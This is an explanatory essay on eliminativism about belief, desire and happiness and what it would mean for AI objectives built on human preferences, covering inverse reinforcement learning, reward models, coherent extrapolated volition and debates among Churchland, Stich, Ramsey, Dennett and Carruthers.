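# Eliminativism about belief, desire and happiness, and AI objectives defined over human preferences

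## What eliminativism claims and what preference-based objectives assume

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily ascribe to one another do not exist, and that a mature science of the mind will not include them. Its usual targets are belief and desire. James Cornman coined the name in 1968, and Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and Stephen Stich made the view famous in the 1980s.

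Much of the work on making AI systems act as people want describes its aim in psychological terms, such as satisfying human preferences, relieving distress or promoting wellbeing. Suppose a designer tells an AI system to satisfy human desires, and science later finds that there is no such state as desire. What the designer has told the system to do then depends on exactly what science found and on how the instruction used the word "desire".

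### Folk psychology

When Anna gets up from her desk and walks to the kitchen, almost anyone could explain it by saying that she wants coffee and believes there is some there. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions "folk psychology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* (William Ramsey, revised 2024) describes it as a set of kinds, such as belief, desire and pain, and a set of generalisations that connect these states to each other and to behaviour. The generalisation that applies to Anna is roughly that a person who desires something, and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, will tend to take that action unless something interferes.

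Beliefs and desires are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, or mental states directed at a proposition. For example, Anna might believe that there is coffee in the kitchen, or want it to be true that she drinks some. In the common-sense view, such states have causes and effects, so the smell of coffee produces Anna's belief and the belief helps to get her out of her chair. They also have content, which means that they are about something and can be wrong about it. If the coffee tin is empty, Anna's belief is false, but it still explains why she walked to the kitchen. Churchland argued that nothing in the brain will fit this description, partly because folk psychology, the common-sense account of the mind, has made so little progress and has nothing to offer on matters such as dreams and mental illness.

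An eliminativist doesn't have to hold that folk psychology is a theory in any strict sense. Ramsey says an eliminativist about desire needs only two claims: that the concept of desire sets requirements a state must meet to count as a desire, and that nothing comes close to meeting them. He points out that cherubs are presumably not part of a quasi-scientific theory, but that this gives us no reason to think they might exist.

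### Reduced, fragmented or empty

It is hard to say what counts as "comes close". Science has revised many everyday kinds and discarded only some of them. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they overturned much of what people had believed about light, but no one concluded that light did not exist. Light is a reduced kind, meaning that science identified it with something real. If desire is also a reduced kind, the instruction to satisfy human desires still refers to something real, and the designer gains a better account of what that is.

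People once explained convulsions and strange speech by demonic possession, but nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be called a demon. "Demon" is therefore an empty term, one that refers to nothing. A healer ordered to drive the demons out of his patients cannot obey, because there are none, but the patients are still ill, and someone who understood why the order was given might still help them. If desires are like demons, an AI system ordered to satisfy desires would be in roughly the healer's position.

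Weeds are a different case again. They are real plants and a gardener can pull them up, but botanists have no use for the category, which depends on what people happen to want in their gardens and cuts across the natural kinds of plant. Call this a fragmented kind: its members exist, but they belong to several distinct scientific kinds. The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks that "concept", as psychologists use the word, is like this. It covers stored prototypes, stored examples and small theories, and he would have psychologists study these separately and drop the general word. If desire is fragmented, an order to satisfy desires is ambiguous. It picks out several things, and a system that serves one of them may neglect another or work against it. (Gardeners get by without botany, of course, and perhaps an AI system could get by in the same way.)

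Machery calls his own recommendation "scientific eliminativism", and other philosophers use the word just as loosely. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, calls this a mistake, mainly because "There are weeds, but botanists should not use the category" is not a milder version of "there are no weeds". Anyone who holds the first must deny the second. He also points to Richard Rorty, who in 1965 appeared to claim both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. It took philosophers several years to get clear that these claims are incompatible, since if sensations are brain processes, then sensations exist. Reclassifying or renaming a thing also implies that it exists. Doctors no longer speak of consumption, but the word did refer to a disease, now called tuberculosis. Ramsey would call the weeds case "kind dissolutionism" and keep "eliminativism"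 for cases like demons, where the claim is that the things do not exist.

Tümkaya (2026) replies in *Method Before Ontology* that Ramsey has the order backwards. On his reading, the founding texts treated eliminativism first as a method for revising, replacing or retiring psychological terms under pressure from science, and any verdict about what exists came later and depended on how the science went. Quine and Rorty knew the distinction between reducing a kind and eliminating it but argued that it mattered little. Tümkaya adds that if Ramsey's definition is right, hardly any of the founders were eliminativists. He may well be right about the founders, but Ramsey's distinction is worth keeping for AI objectives. A system can carry out an order about a fragmented kind in several ways, but it cannot carry out an order about a kind with no members.

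The line between terms that have been reduced and terms that refer to nothing is less clear than the examples suggest. Stich, once a leading eliminativist, came to doubt that there is any principled way to say how much of a theory may be false before its terms refer to nothing. Ramsey answers that one can know that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing without having a theory of reference. That answer works for easy cases, but desire may not be one. There are many possible outcomes between full reduction and full elimination, in which some of what people believe about desire survives and some does not. The Churchlands themselves have preferred the name "revisionary materialism" for their view.

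### Objectives that infer what people want

An AI system's objective is whatever its designers train or tell it to bring about. A mental kind such as desire can be part of the objective's definition, so that the objective is about desires. Or it can enter only through the data, as when designers train a system on the preferences people express but define its objective in other terms.

One family of objectives starts from behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from someone's actions which reward function they are maximising. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this method to give robots the right aim. In their example, people's morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee, and a robot that learns this should help them get it without coming to want coffee itself.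 They therefore framed the problem as a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward but only the human knows the reward function.

In one toy version, the rule is a single number, θ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight the person puts on paperclips. The rest of the weight goes on staples. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.6, 90 paperclips are worth 54 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should make paperclips. If θ is 0.5, the paperclips are worth only 45, so it should make the mixed batch. The robot has to estimate θ from what it sees the person make.

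Here the definition of the objective refers to a mental kind. The data are only actions, which we could record without using the concept of desire, but the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward. If nothing in people corresponds to θ, the robot is estimating a quantity that has no true value.

But θ can also stand for other things. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Their θ was the plan of the finished house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which only the builder could see. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder placed or broke 158 blocks on average, compared with 200 when working alone, and the houses were more complete. An eliminativist can accept this, because the plan is an arrangement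 of blocks that the experimenters drew from a dataset. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about the ambitious case, where the assistant has to infer what someone wants out of life, which no dataset records.

To get from actions to a reward function, researchers need a choice model, an assumption that links what a person wants to what the person chooses. Nobody always picks the option she likes better. In the usual choice model better options win more often, and how much more often depends only on the gap in reward:

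P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and exp is the exponential function. If r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 2, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person chooses A with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. It is closely related to the Elo rating used in chess, where a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

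*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general form called Boltzmann rationality, which multiplies the rewards by a constant for the chooser's reliability. When the constant is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, the person gets closer to always picking the better option. The paper criticises the assumption behind every form of the formula that a single reward or utility function can represent a person's preferences, so that everything the person cares about fits on one scale.

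The same formula underlies reward models, the family of objectives behind modern chatbots. Engineers fit a network, the reward model, to human comparisons until it predicts which of two AI outputs people prefer, then train the AI system to score well on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They described the reward as a latent factor that explains the human's judgments, meaning an unobserved quantity assumed in order to account for the pattern of answers.

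Researchers who use the same equation differ on whether that factor is a mental state. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) treats the fitted network as a model of the human's internal reward function, which is responsible for the preferences the human indicates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the formula is a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and that the number stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using. The modest reading fits the practice better, because the fitting works the same way when the labels come from another AI system or from a program that checks the answer, and then there is no person whose internal reward it could describe. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal at best a proxy. He also describes the technique as one part of a longer training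 process that includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, which need not involve human comparisons.

On the modest reading, preferences, as mental states, appear only in the data, in the judgments of the people who compare answers. An eliminativist could redescribe even those judgments as clicks on one answer or the other. The network would still predict the clicks, and training would run as before, whether or not any state of preferring lay behind them. But the designer would no longer be justified in describing a high score as the satisfaction of somebody's preferences.

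One detail does not fit this redescription. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters have some constant chance of making an error however large the gap in reward. With that correction the 73% becomes 71%, and no gap can push the figure above 95%. But an error here is a choice that goes against what the person prefers. If there is no fact about what she prefers, her choices of B are part of the pattern, not mistakes. Some economists would accept that, because they use "preference" to mean only a pattern in choices. Eliminativism does not threaten preferences in that sense, but the definition loses the difference between what Anna wants and what she grabs in a hurry, which designers rely on when they speak of error in the data.

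### Objectives that name a mental state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Every stage of the extrapolation assumes beliefs or desires. It starts from what people want and believe now, gives them more true beliefs, and ends with what they would then want. Of the families of objectives discussed here, this one is the most exposed to eliminativism. If there were no desires, a reward model could still predict clicks, but there would be nothing to extrapolate.

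The remaining family consists of aims that a designer states in words, such as promoting the user's wellbeing or reducing distress. Nobody has to fit a reward function, and the objective depends entirely on what "wellbeing" or "distress" means. The mental kind is therefore part of the definition. Whether it is also in the data depends on how the designer checks the result. A questionnaire that asks people how they feel puts folk psychology into the data. A hormone level does not, but the designer must have chosen that hormone because she took it to track distress, so she still relied on the everyday kind to choose what to measure. Distress is a feeling rather than a propositional attitude, so arguments against sentence-like beliefs and desires do not automatically apply to it. A designer who gives up on desire could still hope to aim an AI system at reducing distress, provided that distress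 is a single kind of state.

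## Beliefs and desires as sentence-like states: the case for elimination and the replies

People report a belief by attaching a sentence to someone, as in "Anna believes that there is coffee in the kitchen". It is natural to suppose that Anna has a separate internal state with exactly that meaning, and that this state either did or did not help cause her to get out of her chair. People report desires in the same way. Most arguments for eliminativism try to show that brains contain no such states. If they are right, the phrase "human desires" in "satisfy human desires", taken most literally, refers to nothing.

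### Churchland's argument

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, began from the claim that folk psychology is an empirical theory that people use without noticing and that could turn out to be false. His evidence was that people explain and predict one another's behaviour all the time, and that explanations need laws, even if only rough ones. He wrote out several such laws. If someone fears that p, she wants it not to be true that p. If she hopes that p and then learns that p, she is pleased. Another explains Anna's trip to the kitchen.

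These laws have the same form as laws in physics. A physicist fills the gap in "has a mass of ... kilograms" with a number and uses arithmetic to relate one quantity to another. Someone explaining what Anna does fills the gap in "believes that ..." with a proposition and uses logic to relate one state to another. Churchland thinks that introspection also loses its special authority on this view. If people use a theory to classify their own inner states, Anna may be as wrong to feel certain that she has beliefs as ancient people were to feel certain that the heavens turn daily.

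Churchland then listed things the theory leaves unexplained, such as mental illness, creative imagination, the function of sleep, memory retrieval, depth perception, and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. He dwelt on learning, which the folk view treats as storing and manipulating beliefs. A baby has to learn how to do that, so the theory cannot explain how learning starts. Churchland granted that such gaps do not make a theory false, but he took them to show that it is shallow. Even that seems a little unfair. Nobody appealed to beliefs and desires to explain depth perception, and a theory can explain well why people do things without explaining everything else the brain does.

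Churchland next argued that folk psychology has stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and over the last two or three thousand years they have retreated to explaining only the higher animals this way. Even there, he saw no real progress since Sophocles. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that folk psychology has stimulated fruitful research in scientific psychology. The reward functions and choice models that AI researchers use arguably descend from it too, with numbers in place of "wants".

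The last premise, poor fit with the rest of science, matters most to the argument. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one growing account of human beings, and Paul Churchland saw no prospect of reducing beliefs and desires to anything in it. In 1986 Patricia Churchland made the point more concrete, arguing that a brain has spiking frequencies and spreading activation, and that it is hard to see where anything structured like a sentence would be found among them.

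Despite his reputation for a stronger view, Churchland concluded only that a theory with this record was a serious candidate for elimination, and that the facts so far required people only to take the possibility seriously. To help readers imagine elimination, he sketched a future neuroscience that describes a person's state as a kind of solid in four or five dimensions. A spoken sentence would be a one-dimensional projection of that solid, like a shadow on a wall. Sentences would still carry enough information about the speaker's inner state to sustain a tradition like alchemy among people who had nothing better, but the real laws would hold between the solids.

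Another argument for elimination is inductive. Folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all turned out to be badly mistaken, and the mind is a harder subject than any of these, so it would be surprising if common sense had got it right. This is a convincing argument that folk psychology contains large errors, but a much weaker one that beliefs do not exist, because most of those failed theories were about real things, such as falling stones. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made the same point about astronomy: it would be a joke to suggest that Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist.

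### Sorting mental states by content

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich argued that science should not sort mental states by their content. People sort beliefs this way in everyday life, so that Anna and her neighbour share a belief if both believe that the shop is shut. Stich thought the method was too vague for science, ignored features that affect what a state causes, and broke down with small children and people with serious mental illness. If a four-year-old says that her grandfather has died and then asks when he is coming to lunch, neither "she believes he has died" nor "she doesn't believe it" seems quite right. Yet some state in her produced both remarks, and a psychologist could study what it does. Stich proposed sorting such states by their form and causal powers instead.

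On Ramsey's reading, this would make beliefs like weeds, which exist, rather than demons, which don't. Stich's proposal also keeps states that do much of what people expect of beliefs, so an AI system told to take account of what people believe would still have something to consider.

### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew the stronger conclusion. They argued that people ordinarily take beliefs to have three features, which together they called propositional modularity: each belief is a separate state, has a meaning, and can cause behaviour and other beliefs. If Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, he may have forgotten nothing else, so people must be able to lose beliefs one at a time. Their other main example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came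 back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and there is a fact about which it was.

They then built a small neural network for which that question makes no sense. They coded 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "cats have fleas", each as a pattern of activity across 16 input units. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connection weights, plus a bias (an adjustable constant) for each hidden and output unit. Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusted the weights and biases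 until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

The trained network also gave correct outputs for propositions outside its training set, which included "dogs have legs" but not "cats have legs" or "cats have scales". It output "true" for "cats have legs" and "false" for "cats have scales". So in some sense the network held information about cats and dogs, but no weight or unit stood for the fact that dogs have fur. Every output depended on many weights, and each weight contributed to many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer, as one can ask whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel.

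They trained a second network in the same way on the same propositions plus one more. In an older kind of memory model, where each proposition has its own node, adding a fact means adding a node. Here the extra proposition changed weights throughout the network, and no part of the difference between the two networks could be identified as the added fact. They argued that any number of networks could store the information that dogs have fur without having anything in common that the theory of such networks could describe. A psychology built on these networks would therefore not treat the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, although common sense does.

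The argument supports the claim that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them. The paper leaves open whether human memory does work this way, and predicts that some readers will instead take the existence of beliefs as a reason to reject the networks as models of memory. Critics at the time doubted that such models could ever store a few thousand propositions. The success of large language models has removed that objection, though it does not show that people store facts in the same way. Critics also pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are from one remark, without massive retraining, and this difference is harder to dismiss.

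The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a way to recover individual beliefs from a network of this kind. Someone sees a car crash and dials the emergency number. She would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled whatever she believed about cats. On Clark's view, this shows that the belief about the crash was a cause, even if we cannot locate it in the network. In his 1991 reply, *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objected that the test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons. Suppose that Clouseau in fact reasoned from his belief about the train. Had he lacked that belief, the one about the hotel might have come to mind and led him to the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Such cases are common, because people often have more than one reason for what they do.

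Others deny that common sense makes any claim about how the brain stores beliefs and desires. Bogdan (2015) describes everyday psychology as a practice of recording and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to a particular architecture of the mind. If he is right, a discovery about that architecture cannot refute it. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares the case with physics, where quantum theory does not vindicate the everyday view of middle-sized objects, yet no one concludes that there are no tables. How far these replies succeed depends on whether the Clouseau question is a real part of the concept of belief. It seems to be, at least in court, where people argue at length about which of two motives someone acted on.

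### Can an eliminativist believe in eliminativism?

The quickest objection is that the view refutes itself. In the version that Lynne Rudder Baker and others defended in the 1980s, to assert something sincerely is to believe it, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Churchland answered with a parody that he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, when people thought that a vital spirit made things alive, someone might have told a sceptic that if there is no vital spirit, then the sceptic has none, and so is dead and uttering meaningless noise. That argument fails because it assumes the theory of life that the sceptic rejects. The self-refutation objection likewise assumes that assertion requires belief, which is part of the folk psychology that the eliminativist proposes to give up.

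Paul Boghossian's 1990 version is harder to answer. He argued that any argument against the content of mental states works equally well against the content of sentences. An eliminativist who accepts this must say that no sentence has truth conditions, and also that some claims about the mind are false, which looks incoherent. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian had assumed a theory of meaning based on truth conditions, which an eliminativist would also reject. They admitted that eliminativists would then need a new theory of meaning, and that the size of this task makes eliminativism implausible, though not incoherent.

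This objection bears on AI objectives in a way that Baker's does not. Suppose a designer removes "desire" from an AI system's instructions on the ground that nothing has content. If Boghossian is right about where that claim leads, the remaining instructions have no content either, including the one about building a house out of blocks. Only the narrower arguments, which say that beliefs and desires in particular are not what people take them to be, could leave other objectives intact.

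### Whether brains are the place to look

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought the Churchlands were looking at the wrong level. If the mind is something like the brain's program, we shouldn't expect to find beliefs by examining neurons, just as we wouldn't expect to find a spreadsheet by examining transistors. On Fodor's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, to believe that the earth moves is to have a representation in the brain that means that the earth moves and functions as a belief in the brain's computations. He took such representations to be sentences in an inner language. This would explain how thoughts can be physical causes and also follow logic. Someone who believes that if it rains it will pour, and then learns that it will rain, will typically come to believe that it will pour. A computer can make the same step by manipulating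 symbols according to their shape alone.

Churchland replied with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, one of which they called mercury. Suppose that an alchemist, faced with atomic chemistry, had replied that being "ensouled by mercury" was a functional state, the disposition to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other things in the same state. The metal's composition would then be irrelevant, and no chemist could refute him. Churchland argued that since this defence would protect any failed theory, it is no evidence for folk psychology.

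Ramsey and colleagues offered their networks as an account of memory at Fodor's own level, competing with models that give each fact its own node, rather than as an account of the underlying hardware. The dispute therefore depends on an empirical question about human memory, which an appeal to levels cannot settle.

The comparison with alchemy is a good warning, but it is unfair in one respect. By Churchland's own account, alchemists owed most of their practical control to craft knowledge learned as apprentices, and little to the theory of spirits. Predictions about people seem to rely much more heavily on the theory of beliefs and desires. If we hear that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just learned that she will be at tonight's party, we can predict that he will stay away without ever having watched him at a party. Eliminativists reply that vitalism and phlogiston also looked successful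 until something better came along. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it does not show that the success of belief-desire predictions is an illusion.

### Patterns, roles and reference

Daniel Dennett accepts that folk psychology predicts behavior well but denies that this tells us much about the inside of the head. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" he counted a pattern as real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Small groups of cells called gliders seem to crawl across the grid, and an observer who tracks them can predict much of what happens without computing every cell, although the rules apply only to individual cells. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behavior. As Stich remarked, on a view like this no discovery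 about the underlying mechanism could show that people have no beliefs, as long as they go on behaving as they do.

This view leaves some everyday questions without answers. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and Clouseau would have behaved identically either way, there may be no fact about whether he reasoned from the hotel or the train. Dennett accepted something similar about error. Two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each treating different acts as noise, and there need be no further fact about which of them is right. The view still partly helps a designer who infers rewards from choices. She can distinguish what Anna wants from what Anna grabs in a hurry, because departures from a pattern count as slips. But another designer could draw the line elsewhere with equal justification.

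Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended beliefs in 1990 by arguing that folk psychology assumes very little about what beliefs are. On this kind of view, to have a belief is to have a state that fills the right role, one that perception produces and that combines with desires to lead to action. The state can be made of anything and need not resemble a sentence. People's behaviour is good evidence that something fills these roles, so eliminativism is possible but unlikely. An eliminativist will reply that the role also includes causing one inference while playing no part in another, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel might. Both sides agree about every weight in the small network, but on Jackson and Pettit's reading it may well have beliefs, and on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's it has none.

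Stich eventually decided that disputes like this have no answer. To move from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", one needs a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word refer to something. One candidate is that a word refers to whatever fits most of the descriptions people associate with it. On a strict version of this, a few mistakes in a theory would mean that nothing it mentions exists, and since every current theory probably contains a few mistakes, hardly anything would exist. The main alternative is that a word keeps referring to whatever it was first used for, however wrong people have been about it. William Lycan took this view of "belief" and was willing to give up large parts of the folk theory while maintaining that he was still talking about beliefs. But then it is hard to see why phlogiston does not exist, since we could say that it is oxygen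 and that the early chemists were wrong about much of it.

In 1990, Stich, Ramsey and Garon thought that the right theory of reference must lie somewhere in between, but a year later Stich thought there was no right theory. Philosophers test theories of reference against intuitions about cases, and he argued that when a theory turns out to be seriously wrong, most people have no clear intuition about whether its terms still refer. If so, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false exactly when eliminativists want to assert it. Stich added that even a definite verdict would be uninteresting, because the relation that intuition picks out is only one of many possible links between words and things. He conceded that he lacked the data to prove his claim about intuitions, and Ramsey's point that some cases are clear still stands.

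Stich's argument is helpful for AI objectives because it suggests asking which properties of desire an objective relies on, instead of whether "desire" refers. Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires that something in people ranks outcomes and guides choice in a fairly stable way. It does not require sentences in the head, or separate states that people can lose one at a time, so the small network does not directly threaten it. The network would be a much bigger problem for an instruction to find out which of Anna's desires moved her today and satisfy that one.

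### Revising belief instead of abolishing it

Tümkaya, who reads eliminativism as a method, emphasizes that these arguments are conditional. Ramsey, Stich and Garon made a conditional claim, and Churchland, on this reading, was betting on how neuroscience would develop. Flaws in folk psychology put its terms at risk only once a rival theory appears that is likely to prove better. This makes eliminativism much easier to accept, perhaps too easy, since being ready to revise is compatible with every outcome, including one in which beliefs survive intact. Still, on this method, it is sensible to treat the psychological words in AI objectives as provisional.

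The philosopher Peter Carruthers has revised the category of belief in this way. In *Belief and Knowledge*, which summarizes one part of his 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions*, he argues that the everyday category contains at least two kinds of state. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as that umbrellas keep off rain, and episodic memory holds particular events, such as getting soaked last Tuesday. He argues that the two differ in the type of content they carry and in what they do, and that they depend on partly separate brain networks. This makes belief look like a fragmented kind, though only mildly, because he still calls both of them beliefs.

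Carruthers goes further with the beliefs philosophers favor, those a person reaches by weighing evidence and making up her mind. Following Keith Frankish, he argues that the result is often an intention. When a juror considers the testimony and reaches a guilty verdict, she commits herself to thinking and acting from then on as if the defendant were guilty. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to come to fit an intention, so on this account the juror's verdict is not a belief. Carruthers still accepts that people have graded expectations. He thinks human and other animal brains represent how likely things are as rough magnitudes, somewhat as one senses that one pile is bigger than another, and combine these with magnitudes for how good the outcomes would be.

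### Why inferring wants requires beliefs

Suppose a woman carries an umbrella. An observer who concludes that she wants to stay dry has assumed that she expects rain. If she expects sun, she may want shade, and if she expects to see the friend who lent it to her, she may only want to return it. The observer also cannot infer what she expects from her behaviour alone, because carrying the umbrella is evidence that she expects rain only if she wants to stay dry. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made this point in the 1950s against behaviourists, who hoped to define each mental state by the behaviour that goes with it. The definition of any one state had to mention other mental states, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now agree that the project failed for this reason.

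Suppose that carrying the umbrella reduces its owner's reward by 1 unit, that staying dry on a wet day is worth w to her, and that she puts the chance of rain at p. Taking the umbrella is then worth p × w − 1 to her, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Under the choice model from the previous section, if she takes it on 73% of days, the gap between these values is 1, so p × w must be 2. We can infer only this product from her behaviour. She may be certain of rain every day and care very little about getting wet (w = 2), or think the chance of rain is one in ten and care ten times as much (w = 20). An AI system that misjudges her probability of rain by some factor will therefore misjudge how much she values staying dry by the same factor.

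In the paperclip game, the robot never faced this problem because the person was assumed to know what her choices would produce. Outside such games, a system has to estimate people's beliefs as well as their wants. The arguments against sentence-like beliefs are less of a problem here than one might expect, since a rough magnitude of the kind Carruthers describes could fill the role of p. Evidence that people had no stable expectations of any sort would be a much more serious problem.

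But splitting belief into commitments and likelihoods also causes a problem. We could ask the umbrella's owner whether she thinks it will rain, but if Carruthers is right, her answer may report a commitment that differs from the likelihood her brain is using. Her commitment can also affect what she does. If she has firmly decided that the forecast is wrong, she will leave the umbrella at home, and an observer who knows only her behaviour and the forecast will conclude that she does not mind the rain.

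Some actions do not come from beliefs and desires. Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, lists habits, fast skilled movements and the direct products of emotion, such as turning to run from a sudden threat. In his example, a professional tennis player starts his return before he is conscious of where the serve is going. The player may later say that he saw heavy topspin coming to his forehand and decided to drive the ball down the line. A system that accepted this report would credit him with a belief and a decision that had no part in the stroke.

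## Coherent extrapolated volition if there are no desires

Someone who sees a woman carrying an umbrella may infer that she currently wants to stay dry. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI system would have to work out what she would want on reflection, do the same for everyone else, and act where the results agree.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example. Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A and his "volition" is box B, and that simply handing him box A would not really help him.

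Yudkowsky gave four explanations of why not. First, Fred would be disappointed when he opened box A. Second, he would look back and wish he had chosen B. Third, he wanted the box with the diamond and picked A only because he guessed that the diamond was there. Fourth, if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. Yudkowsky offered these as several ways of stating one problem, but an eliminativist would not treat them alike. The third relies on Fred having a desire and something like a belief. The fourth mostly describes what he would have done in other circumstances, and if we change "had known" to "had looked inside both boxes", it mentions no belief or desire.

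### The procedure step by step

Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so working out what he would want from an AI takes more than telling him about a diamond. The table applies the procedure to him and shows where each step relies on beliefs or desires.

| Step | What the AI system does | Beliefs or desires it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Takes a readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind | None for the readout; probably both for the model |
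| Choosing what counts | Works out which of his desires Fred would want it to include | Desires, and desires about them |
| Knowing more | Corrects his mistakes and adds facts he lacks | Beliefs, which it changes, and desires, which it keeps |
| Thinking faster | Gives him more time and brainpower, so that he finds, say, a simpler way to reach a banana | A desire that stays the same while the plan changes |
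| Becoming who he wishes to be | Weakens motives that he would disown | Desires about his own desires |
| Growing up with others | Models how people would influence one another | Everyone's beliefs and desires |
| Finding agreement | Compares people's results and how strongly they hold them | The desires that come out of the earlier steps |
| Acting | Does what people agree on, which may include replacing the procedure | None beyond those |

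The fifth step is the most intrusive. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI system looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

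Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a mild and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to keep track of "muddle", meaning self-contradiction in what a person wants, and "spread", meaning how unpredictable the result is. If there is too much of either, the system should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

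### Aristotle's aeroplane

In 2013 someone asked on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky's ideas were often discussed, whether CEV presupposes that eliminative materialism is false. The questioner worried that the concepts of "desire" and "value" come from people who knew nothing about how brains work. On this view, brains observe themselves so poorly that they make up a kind of mythology to explain their own behaviour, and an algorithm that searches a person's brain for values may be looking for something that was never there. In the worst case, running CEV would be like telling an AI to design a better aeroplane using Aristotle's physics.

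The comparison is only partly right. A customer who believes Aristotle's physics can still order an aeroplane that crosses the sea, and an engineer can build it with modern physics. Likewise, an AI system could use the best available neuroscience to carry out an order its designer gave in everyday words. But Aristotle also held that each kind of matter has a natural place, and no engineer can build a machine whose natural place is the sky. The objection succeeds only if "what people would want" is like "natural place" rather than "crosses the sea".

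One reply directed the questioner to a series of posts that Scott Alexander wrote in 2011 under the name Yvain. The series opens with *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, about a robot that sweeps its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever it detects enough blue. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to get rid of blue things, but when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and ignores the projector. When someone fits a lens that swaps blue and yellow, it shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens. Giving the robot human-level intelligence in a separate module doesn't change its behaviour, though the module may be ashamed of what the robot does. Alexander concludes that the robot has no goal and only executes a behaviour, and that any goal belonged to the people who built it.

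In *Secrets of the eliminati*, Alexander suggested that people may be somewhat like this. Most people would run out of a burning building, but few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of one's body after death in the hope of revival. One could argue that running reveals a strong dislike of death, so these people should want cryonics, or equally that refusing cryonics reveals indifference to death, so they needn't run. He thinks both arguments wrongly assume that the brain holds a single attitude to death, when different situations just set off different behaviours. In his view, a "preference" is what a person's tendencies look like after someone has sorted them into categories.

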